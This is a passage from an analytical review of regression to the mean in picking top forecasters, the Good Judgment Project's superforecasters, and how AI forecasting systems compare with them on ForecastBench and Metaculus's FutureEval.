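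When there is no third round, the worst scorers' results can help show whether regression explains the decline among the best. Regression should raise the worst scores about as much as it lowers the best, as it did with the baseball players. If the best scores fall while the worst stay the same, something else is probably affecting the results.

### Where the bell curve misleads

The figures for the top 2% depend on skill and luck both following a bell curve, but real skill can be skewed, with a few people far above or below everyone else. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 forecasters have a skill of 50 and the other 20 have a skill of 80, with luck that has a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is only 0.41, so Kelley's formula turns a score of 80 into an estimate of about 63. That estimate is far too low, because anyone who scores 80 is almost certainly one of the 20 and will average 80 in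 future.

Now suppose instead that the 20 unusual people have a skill of 20 and everyone else has a skill of 50. The reliability is still 0.41. This time the top 2% score about 62 and the formula predicts 55 on the retest, but they actually average 50, because their skill was no higher than that. This should worry anyone who recruits volunteers online, because a few people who don't try can produce a respectable retest correlation even when the top scorers have no special skill. Recalculating the correlation without the worst scorers would expose the problem.

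People who answer fewer questions are also more likely to get extreme scores. If 100 questions give a reliability of 0.65, 20 similar questions give about 0.27 and 400 give about 0.88. Someone who scores 74 therefore has an estimated skill of about 56 if they answered 20 questions and about 71 if they answered 400.

Efron and Morris show how much shrinkage can change a ranking, using toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate had 29% more infections than expected for the ages of its people, but its sample was too small for that figure to mean much. Shrinkage reduced the figure to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The second-place city's figure was much more precise and fell only from 21% to 19%, so that city moved into first. An evaluator who picks the top 2% from a mixed field without this adjustment will pick too many people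 who answered only a few questions.

Finally, luck can be shared across questions. Suppose 30 of a tournament's 100 questions depend on whether a war spreads. Forecasters who expect it to spread will do well on all 30 if they are right, even though they made only one good guess. Splitting the questions at random doesn't reveal this, because about 15 of the 30 land in each half and the same people do well in both. Reliability looks high until the next season, when the questions are about something else. Splitting the questions by period or topic is safer.

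The effect of shared luck varies from test to test. Xu and colleagues found that allowing for links between tasks from the same software project changed their SWE-bench Verified correction by only 0.04 points. Yang and Chen found a large effect in a family of five related models. The correlation between the models' scores was 0.46 when each question in a multiple-choice exam was treated as a separate draw, but 0.92 when each subject was.

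### Can the top scorer be less skilled than the runner-up?

When luck follows a bell curve, a higher score always points to more skill on average, even after regression to the mean. But in a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, the most extreme performers can be less skilled than those just below them. Liu and Tsay explain that for this to happen, early luck must make later success more likely, as when a song gets played because it is already popular, and the strength of this feedback must vary more than skill does. The most extreme results then go mainly to people who had a lucky start and strong feedback, whether or not they were especially skilled.

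Liu and Tsay's example is a study of 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a top 20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, worked out when this happens in a related model. Half of the firms have a skill of 1 and the rest have zero, and each firm's performance is its skill plus luck. In every period, the worst tenth drop out and new firms replace them. If each firm keeps the luck it started with, the result depends on how common extreme luck is. With bell-curve luck, the longer a firm has survived, the more likely it is to be skilled. With a "long-tailed" distribution, where extreme luck is rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the share of skilled firms rises at first and then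 falls back toward one half. To perform above 100, a skilled firm needs luck above 99 and an unskilled firm needs luck above 100. These are almost equally common under a long-tailed distribution, so a performance above 100 is almost no evidence of skill. If firms get new luck in every period, the problem disappears, whatever the distribution.

Judging forecasters by their most famous success can create a similar problem. Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the pair examined three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts who had been right about a big event when most others were wrong were the worst forecasters over the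 long term. Someone who regularly makes extreme predictions has more chances to get one right, but will usually be wrong.

An expert baseline built on average Brier scores is mostly safe from this. Each question is scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), so no single success can make up for a long run of failures, and luck averaged over 100 separate questions follows roughly a bell curve. The forecaster with the best average is therefore still the best choice, though probably not as good as the score suggests. Prediction markets are riskier. As Atanasov and Himmelstein note, the Good Judgment Project ranked traders in its markets by their earnings, and an early win leaves a trader with more money to bet.

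## Do superforecasters keep their lead?

Superforecasters are a good test of whether people picked for past success stay ahead, because researchers picked them by measured accuracy and kept scoring them for years. They came from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Five university teams gave probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), the project was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

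Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe those first two years. The project began the first year with 2,246 volunteers and the second with 1,648, and scored them on 85 and then 114 questions. Volunteers could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed, and their score was averaged over all the days the question was open. Those who answered at least 25 questions earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

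After the first year, the project invited its best forecasters to join elite teams. According to *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018), a forecaster had to answer at least 45 questions and score in the top 2% of their experimental group to qualify. If someone declined, the project invited the next most accurate person. It selected 60 people this way, five from each of 12 groups, and formed five teams of 12. It then named a new top 2% each year.

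Sixty people are 2.7% of the 2,246 who started, so "top 2%" slightly overstates how selective the first round was. The cutoff is also arbitrary. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that there is no evidence of a natural gap between the people Tetlock named superforecasters and everyone else.

### Did they defy regression to the mean?

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers and colleagues wrote that superforecasters stayed highly accurate, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row". They had already reported no sign of regression in 2014, after the elite teams' first year. The table gives average Brier scores for that year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. (Mellers and colleagues used the longer Brier scale, so these are half their published figures.)

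| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters kept their large lead through the last three years of the tournament. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives their average score for those years as 0.093, compared with 0.136 for trained teams and 0.189 for untrained individuals.

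But superforecasters could have regressed a lot toward the mean and still had a big lead in the second year. The table compares them with other people in the same year. A test for regression would compare their first-year and second-year leads, but the main 2014 paper doesn't give first-year scores for the 60 superforecasters.

An unchanged lead wouldn't show whether luck contributed to the original lead either, because the project moved the superforecasters into elite teams between the two measurements. If they lost a third of their lead because their luck didn't last, and working in the new teams raised it by the same amount, their average would look the same as if luck had played no part.

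Keeping the lead "two years in a row" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because regression to the mean lowers a group's average only in the first round after selection. Steady scores after that show that the group's skill lasts, but not that its original score was free of luck.

### How well does one season predict the next?

The most quoted figures come from *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status and that the correlation between forecasters' performance in one year and the next was 0.65. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected other estimates, which range from 0.18 to 0.75.

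| What the researchers compared | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on two random halves of the questions | 515 in the Good Judgment Project | 0.75 |
| Performance in one year and the next | Good Judgment Project forecasters | 0.65 |
| Leaderboard rank, seasons 2 and 3 | Good Judgment Project forecasters | 0.37 |
| Leaderboard rank, seasons 3 and 4 | Good Judgment Project forecasters | 0.44 |
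| Rank by market earnings, seasons 2 and 3 | Good Judgment Project traders | 0.25 |
| Rank by market earnings, seasons 3 and 4 | Good Judgment Project traders | 0.18 |
| Accuracy on two sets of questions | 326 volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 0.36 |
| Accuracy on two sets of questions | 547 paid online workers in the same competition | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.75 between the halves is high given that each half contained only about 21 questions per person. The standard formula for lengthening a test (twice the correlation, divided by one plus the correlation) gives a reliability of about 0.86 for the full set. If luck on individual questions were the only source of instability in scores, one season's scores would predict the next season's very well. They don't, so something else must change between seasons.

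Changes in effort are one likely cause. Kokotajlo notes that the forecasters were volunteers, who might have a child, fall ill or change jobs, and argues that the 0.65 correlation between seasons therefore understates how predictable accuracy is. That may be true of accuracy under constant effort, but an evaluator who recruits last year's best forecasters will face the same changes in effort, so the correlation between seasons is the right one to use. The questions also change between seasons. Good luck on a group of related questions raises both halves of a forecaster's score for one season but doesn't carry over to the next.

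The leaderboard figures are lower than 0.65 partly because of how the project scored skipped questions. According to Moore and colleagues, people who forecast alone got their group's median score on any question they skipped. The average forecaster answered only 48 questions in the first year, when 85 counted, so much of a leaderboard score could come from other people's forecasts. Horowitz and colleagues call such scores a noisier measure of skill than accuracy on the questions people answered.

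The 0.65 correlation may also be too high as a measure of individual skill. Many returning forecasters stayed in the same experimental group, so someone with training or helpful teammates in the first year usually had them in the second too. Unless Tetlock and Gardner's figure adjusts for this, some of the correlation comes from that training and those teammates.

Market earnings are the least stable measure, probably because a few large bets can decide a season's results. Three of the 12 groups that supplied the original superforecasters traded in prediction markets, so about a quarter of those superforecasters were probably selected by an earnings ranking that barely predicts the next season's.

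*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports figures from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament. The volunteers needed only five forecasts to be included, so some of their scores must have been mostly noise. The paid workers' higher correlation could mean that they differed more in skill, or that some of them consistently didn't try.

*Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a feasibility study with public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, found almost no correlation between scores in the first tournament and the second. But only nine people took part in both, and with so few people a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether forecasting skill lasts.

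For someone choosing forecasters this year to use next year, a year-to-year correlation between 0.4 and 0.65 seems realistic. Selection alone would then leave the top 2% about 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the original field, which is useful but much smaller than their lead of 2.4 in the year they were chosen.

### The 70% figure

At a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% should finish in the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, and no estimate in the table is close to that. Either the 70% figure is based on an easier standard than finishing in the top 2%, or something besides selection kept these people on top.

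AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* traces both the 70% and the 0.65 figures to the same page of *Superforecasting*. Kokotajlo interprets keeping status as staying in the top 2%. That is the natural reading, but neither account explains which group of forecasters the superforecasters were ranked against in the second year, or how the calculation treated people who quit.

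At a correlation of 0.65, about 70% of the original group would finish in the top 12% of the next year's field. If the real criterion was closer to "still good enough for an elite team", that correlation would be enough to explain the figure.

Dropout could also raise the 70% figure. If 10 of 60 superforecasters quit and 35 of the remaining 50 stay in the top 2%, that is 70% of those who stayed but only 58% of those selected. In the project as a whole, few people left during a season (7% in the first year and 3% in the second), but many didn't return for the next one. Returning forecasters made up 86% of the second year's 1,648 participants, or about 1,400 people, so more than a third of the first year's volunteers had left. Superforecasters were probably keener than most, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 27% and 70%.

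The more interesting explanation is that working in elite teams raised the superforecasters' scores. To bring 70% of the group back into the top 2%, the teams would have had to raise their members' scores by about 0.9 standard deviations. That seems like a large effect for a change of teammates, but there is some evidence for it.

### How much of the skill was found, and how much was made?

Mellers and colleagues tested training, teaming and tracking as ways to improve forecasts. Training took about 45 minutes and covered skills such as checking how often similar events had happened before, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Teaming let people share information and argue about their forecasts on a website. Tracking meant putting the best forecasters together.

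The project assigned training and teaming largely at random, so we can be fairly confident that they caused the improvements that followed. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Teams helped more, especially toward the end of the period when a question was open.

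These experiments show how much of the superforecasters' advantage ordinary people could get. In the middle of a question's life, superforecasters beat untrained individuals by 0.100, and trained ordinary teams beat them by 0.055. So training and ordinary teamwork were worth a little over half of the superforecasters' lead. In the first week they were worth less than a third of it, 0.030 out of 0.105. (These are rough comparisons, because forecasters chose which questions to answer.)

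The remaining lead is a mixture of talent and the effect of the elite teams. The 2014 experiment can't separate the two, because the project invited its best forecasters to elite teams and didn't randomly assign any of them to work alone or in ordinary teams.

To get around this, Horowitz and colleagues compared forecasters who had just made the cut for an elite team with those who had just missed it. First-year scores near the cutoff were so close that the two groups should have been about equally skilled, almost as if invitations had been assigned at random. If being on an elite team had no effect, the two groups should also have done about equally well in the second year.

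An invitation improved forecasters' accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). The result hardly changed when Horowitz and colleagues adjusted for other measures of first-year accuracy and for how many questions people answered. They counted everyone who was invited, including those who declined, so that eagerness to join wouldn't distort the comparison. The effect on people who joined was therefore probably larger.

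The 0.265 is in units of the spread of scores on a single question. People's averages over dozens of questions vary much less. If those averages had a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the same units, which is only a guess, an invitation would have improved a person's average by about 0.9 standard deviations. That is roughly enough to raise 27% to 70%. It would also almost exactly offset the 0.85 standard deviations that the superforecasters should have lost through regression to the mean, which would explain why Mellers and colleagues saw no regression.

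If that guess is right, between half and two-thirds of the superforecasters' lead in the second year came from picking the right people, and the rest came from putting them in elite teams. This rough split fits the view in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* that such people are "partly discovered and partly created".

The estimate for elite teams has several limitations. It applies to people near the cutoff, and the very best forecasters may have gained more or less. It includes only people who answered at least 30 questions in the second year, and getting an invitation may have affected who stayed that long. It also combines the effects of new teammates, the title of superforecaster, and training that some of the comparison group never had. Horowitz and colleagues reply that training can't explain the whole effect, since some ordinary teams had it too.

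Motivation was probably a large part of what set superforecasters apart. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. They also answered more questions, averaging 95 compared with 61. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Mellers told Luckbox, in *The Superforecasters*, that selecting them and putting them in teams was the project's strongest intervention.

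Frequent updating helps because a forecast counts every day until the forecaster changes it. But updating can't explain all of the superforecasters' lead, because they were already far ahead in the first week of a question, scoring 0.125 against 0.200 for trained teams (lower is better).

Practice explains less, because most of the forecasters in the comparison groups were also returning for a second year. Moore and colleagues followed 2,860 forecasters over three years and found that those with more years of experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. Calibration is only one part of accuracy, though, so experience may have helped in other ways.

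Moving the best people out also weakened the groups they left. One forecaster, Hatch, told Popular Science, in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that some of the better members of the team had "disappeared". Their removal inflates the superforecasters' lead only slightly, because removing the top 2% lowers the average of everyone else by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. An ordinary team that lost the member who did most of the research might have suffered more.

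### Does the lead carry over to other questions?

Forecasting skill seems to carry over well from one kind of geopolitical question to another. AI Impacts quotes a 2015 analysis in which Mellers and colleagues sorted the project's questions by region, answer format and length, and scored each forecaster separately on each kind. People who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, so someone who is good at questions about Latin America is probably also good at questions about China. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation.

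But nearly all of these were questions about politics and economics that IARPA had screened to be neither too easy nor too hard. Evidence from other kinds of questions is mixed. On the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, superforecasters roughly matched the specialists. That is a good result for generalists, but it is not the kind of lead they had over ordinary volunteers.

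Long horizons are a bigger problem. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 114 days on average, and the longest for about a year and a half. Within that range, according to a finding Kokotajlo quotes, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts is also somewhat encouraging, because experts who were well calibrated on short-term questions tended to be well calibrated on long-term ones, with a correlation of 0.53.

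A correlation like that can exist even if nobody is very good at long-term forecasting. Tetlock found in the same research that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. If the best possible forecast is barely better than a guess, the best forecasters can't be far ahead of anyone else. A superforecaster's record on nine-month questions is therefore weak evidence that their 10-year forecasts deserve special trust, and few 10-year forecasts have reached their resolution dates.

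### Do superforecasters need their teams?

AI evaluators will often want superforecasters to answer questions separately, perhaps in a single sitting. The tournament scored its superforecasters individually, but they worked in elite teams, where they could read their teammates' research, see where others disagreed and return to a question whenever the news changed. Their scores don't measure how well they would have done without those advantages.

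People who forecast well alone tend to keep doing so, or the correlation of 0.75 between halves of the questions would be much lower. It isn't known how much of a superforecaster's lead would remain outside the team. Horowitz and colleagues' result suggests that people near the cutoff, at least, would lose a substantial part of it. The closest figure in the tournament to a one-off forecast is the first-week score, and even that may include some help from teammates.

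When superforecasters serve as an expert baseline, forecasts that they make alone and never update are easier to compare with a single AI forecast, but superforecasters earned their reputation while working together and updating. An AI system that beats these solo forecasts has beaten superforecasters working without their usual advantages. This problem affects ForecastBench and other contests between AI systems and top forecasters.

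### Later track records

Much of the later evidence compares crowds rather than individuals. Tetlock, quoted by Kokotajlo, says the Good Judgment Project outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25% or 30%. This result is best known as the claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. The project's official forecasts combined many people's answers, gave more weight to forecasters with better records and pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. The finding is valuable, but it compares one well-run crowd with another, so it doesn't show how a typical superforecaster would compare with a typical analyst.

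Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. A lead due mostly to luck would be unlikely to survive a new tournament against large crowds. But the company chooses which results appear on its track-record page, so the page probably looks better than a complete record would.

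The academic evidence isn't fully independent either. Mellers and Tetlock, who ran the project, also co-wrote the studies by Moore and colleagues and by Horowitz and colleagues, so the same small group chose most of the comparisons. This is no reason to dismiss the results, since IARPA set the questions and the outcomes were public.

Top forecasters did less well in CSET Foretell, a forecasting tournament about technology and security. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports that they "were not uniformly good" there. It says that another team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the designated "top forecaster" team, whose members were chosen for their records and answered the same questions. One of the review's authors was on the better team, so this source also has an interest in the result.

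## What do the contests between AI systems and top forecasters show?

Superforecasters tend to keep outperforming other people, which makes them a demanding baseline for AI. But language models are hard to test on past events, because their training data may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, describes a test on 177 questions about past events in which an AI system had a slightly better Brier score than a human crowd (0.0934 against 0.0952). The researchers had rescaled the AI's probabilities to improve them, but not the crowd's. Without the rescaling, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd. The AI's search tool may also have returned articles written after the events.

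Two contests avoid this problem by using only questions about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasters who answered once, in 2024. Metaculus's FutureEval compares AI systems with professional forecasters who answer the same questions in the same week. By late 2026, the best AI systems were doing about as well as the humans in both contests.

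### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes software that draws up a new set of questions every two weeks. A set now has 500 questions, half from datasets and half from markets. The software writes dataset questions by filling templates with public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. Each dataset question can cover up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

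Superforecasters have taken part in only one round of ForecastBench, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues gave 39 of them random selections from a set of 200 questions and used the median forecast on each question as the human baseline. An average of about eight people answered each question, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The superforecasters' median beat the best language model of the time (p = 0.01). The comparison needed no adjustment because the people and the models answered the same questions by the same date.

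Later comparisons need an adjustment for question difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds note in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore estimates how difficult each question was and subtracts that estimate from the score.

### The difficulty adjustment, step by step

For market questions, the market itself supplies the estimate of difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, sets out the calculation:

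1. Take the market's price on the day forecasts were due and work out its Brier score. If the market gave 30% to something that happened, the question's difficulty is 0.7 squared, or 0.49.
2. Subtract that from the forecaster's own Brier score. Someone who said 40% scored 0.36, so the adjusted score is −0.13. A negative number means that the forecaster beat the market.
3. Average the adjusted scores over all the forecaster's resolved questions.
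4. Add the average difficulty of all the market questions on the benchmark, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score again.
5. Convert it to the Brier Index, a scale on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score.

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on those questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, whose square root is about 0.244, so their Brier Index was about 75.6.

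Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that treats every Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. It finds the values that best fit all the forecasts at once. The scores of AI models that answered several rounds link those rounds together.

Suppose an older model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.18 on some later ones, so the later questions appear to be 0.03 harder. If superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and a new model scores 0.12 on the later questions, the new model's score adjusted to the 2024 questions is 0.09, which puts it 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. But if the later questions were only 0.01 harder, its adjusted score would be 0.11, and the superforecasters would be 0.01 ahead.

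This method assumes that the older model was equally good in both rounds. Its software doesn't change, but its knowledge goes out of date. If that makes it worse at the later questions, they will look harder than they are and the newer models will get too much credit. To limit this problem, the institute leaves a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past the end of its training data. Any model that answered the 2024 questions is therefore excluded by July 2025 at the latest, so no single model can link 2024 with 2026. The comparison needs at least one more model, and each link adds some error.

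The method also assumes that a harder question is harder by the same amount for every forecaster, human or AI. A year of unusual markets might worsen language models' forecasts and barely affect people's, or the reverse, and no one can check this without collecting new human forecasts.

For market questions, the adjustment mainly assumes that markets are as hard to beat now as in 2024. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since then, the adjustment underrates the newer systems. It also assumes that beating the market is equally easy on every kind of question, but Dominus found that the average forecaster does better against the market when the market is unsure. This hardly matters here, because correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters answered only moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

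The adjustment is still much better than making no adjustment. In the institute's own simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score. But simulations can't show whether the adjustment's assumptions hold for real people and models two years apart.

The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score had not changed. The score fell because newer questions had raised the average difficulty by more than a third, which lowered everyone's Brier Index. Brier Index scores are therefore comparable only if they are from the same day.

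### The July 2026 announcement

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, writes its own search queries, collects recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. The test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

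None of these results is strong evidence of a difference between AI systems and top forecasters, but that doesn't establish that they perform equally well. Besides its caveat about the aging 2024 baseline, the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warned that scores could shift as more questions resolved.

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions alone, the first AI system to do so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgment about one-off events, while looking up a lot of numbers helps with dataset questions.

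On dataset questions, 17 AI entries were above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new systems after about ten days. These early rankings can change. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind systems were above the superforecasters on the same board in March, but three had dropped below them by mid-April.

Parity came in July 2026, sooner than the institute's central forecast. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues had extrapolated the trend in Brier scores and projected parity in March 2027. Using the Brier Index on the same forecasts gave May 2027. Both projections had intervals about two years wide that included July 2026.

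### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied in late July, objecting to the frozen baseline and arguing that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, with little chance to update. Its basic client projects have at least 16 superforecasters on each question, who can discuss it and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment also says that people in the 2024 round had to answer many questions under severe time pressure.

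This is a good reason not to treat the 2024 score as the best that superforecasters can do. Elite teams seem to have supplied a sizable part of the superforecasters' lead in the original tournament. But the AI systems also had to give a single forecast for each market question and couldn't update it, and the human figure was a crowd median rather than one forecaster's score. ForecastBench is a reasonably fair contest between a small crowd of superforecasters and an AI system, each giving one forecast, but it doesn't compare AI systems with the service that Good Judgment sells.

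Good Judgment's third objection is to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing", and says its clients ask about things like new geopolitical risks, where data is scarce. It also notes that AI developers can now study the templates for dataset questions, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time in 2024. If developers have tuned their systems to those templates, the scores will overstate how well the systems forecast other things.

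Good Judgment's commercial interest doesn't make its objections wrong. The institute had already acknowledged the age of the baseline and described models copying market prices. Philip Tetlock helped make the benchmark, so its creators have no obvious reason to belittle superforecasters.

Many superforecasters had similar doubts before the announcement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* covers a survey that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But many superforecasters thought this would be weak evidence of real forecasting skill, because the questions are data-heavy, the baseline is old and many AI systems get to try.

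The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026, but no results appear to have been published as of early December. Good Judgment expects another round like the first would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems both update their forecasts.

Good Judgment also cites more recent evidence that superforecasters can beat markets. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with market prices on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI relied heavily on market prices and was about as accurate as the market, while superforecasters have consistently been more accurate. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so this is a small test on a single topic.

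Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming the Democrat won the undecided one in Alaska. The superforecasters did better mainly because they were more confident in the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. These may reflect one good judgment about the national mood rather than four separate successes. Good Judgment scored its own forecasters, and the comparison didn't include an AI system.

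### Are the AI systems just copying the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives tournament entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, when its software draws up the question set. An AI system can get a respectable score by repeating that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost copies of the prices it had seen. The Forecasting Research Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between the two, and 26 of the model's 122 forecasts were identical to the price.

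Ordinary language models forecast much better when they are given the price. ForecastBench runs its own set of models on the same questions with and without it. Dominus calculated that the typical model scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. The typical model would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged, which would have scored 70.9.

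Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

This test is harder than it looks because it compares each entry with the market price on the day forecasts were due, not the older price that entrants saw. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older one. Even a system that copied the older price exactly would therefore lose by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have improved slightly on the price they were given and still lost.

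Only two entries came close to showing that they could beat the market:

| Entry | Brier score relative to the market | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system of May 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these two results don't need correcting, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This works for the superforecasters, whom researchers picked years earlier for their results on other questions, but less well for Cassi. The institute chose Cassi's system in July because it already led on market questions, and the August test must have included many of the questions that had put it there. Some of its lead over the market is probably luck. The difference between the two entries, 0.0047, is tiny compared with the width of either interval.

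Cassi's system uses market prices but doesn't simply copy them. According to Bastani and colleagues, the early 2026 version made its own forecast first and then compared it with the market price. If they were far apart, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Superforecasters used the price too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Because both sides had the same help, the contest is a fair test of who gives the most accurate final forecast, but a poor test of who could forecast well without a market.

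Agreement with the market isn't proof of copying, because about half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the market price is 2%, most sensible forecasters will also give a probability close to 2%.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about leading language models from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information beyond the price as the models did. But it came out in June, before Cassi's newest system had been on the benchmark long enough to join the main leaderboard. The best AI system had probably begun to add information beyond the market price while most others still added little.

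### FutureEval

FutureEval compares AI systems, or "bots", with a team of human "Pros" instead of a frozen baseline. Metaculus picks the Pros for their past accuracy and for explaining their forecasts clearly. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analyzed the season from January to April 2026. That season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to global temperatures. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus had chosen largely at random.

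Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots that ranked highest on questions the Pros didn't answer, so the contest with the Pros used only held-out questions. It combined each team's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions, so the contest was between two small crowds.

The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Each bot had to answer during the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The short deadline probably hurt the bots' forecasts less than it would have hurt people's. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do a human forecaster's week of research in half an hour. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

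The main measure is the head-to-head score. For a question with a "yes" outcome, this is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the Pro team's. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
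| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

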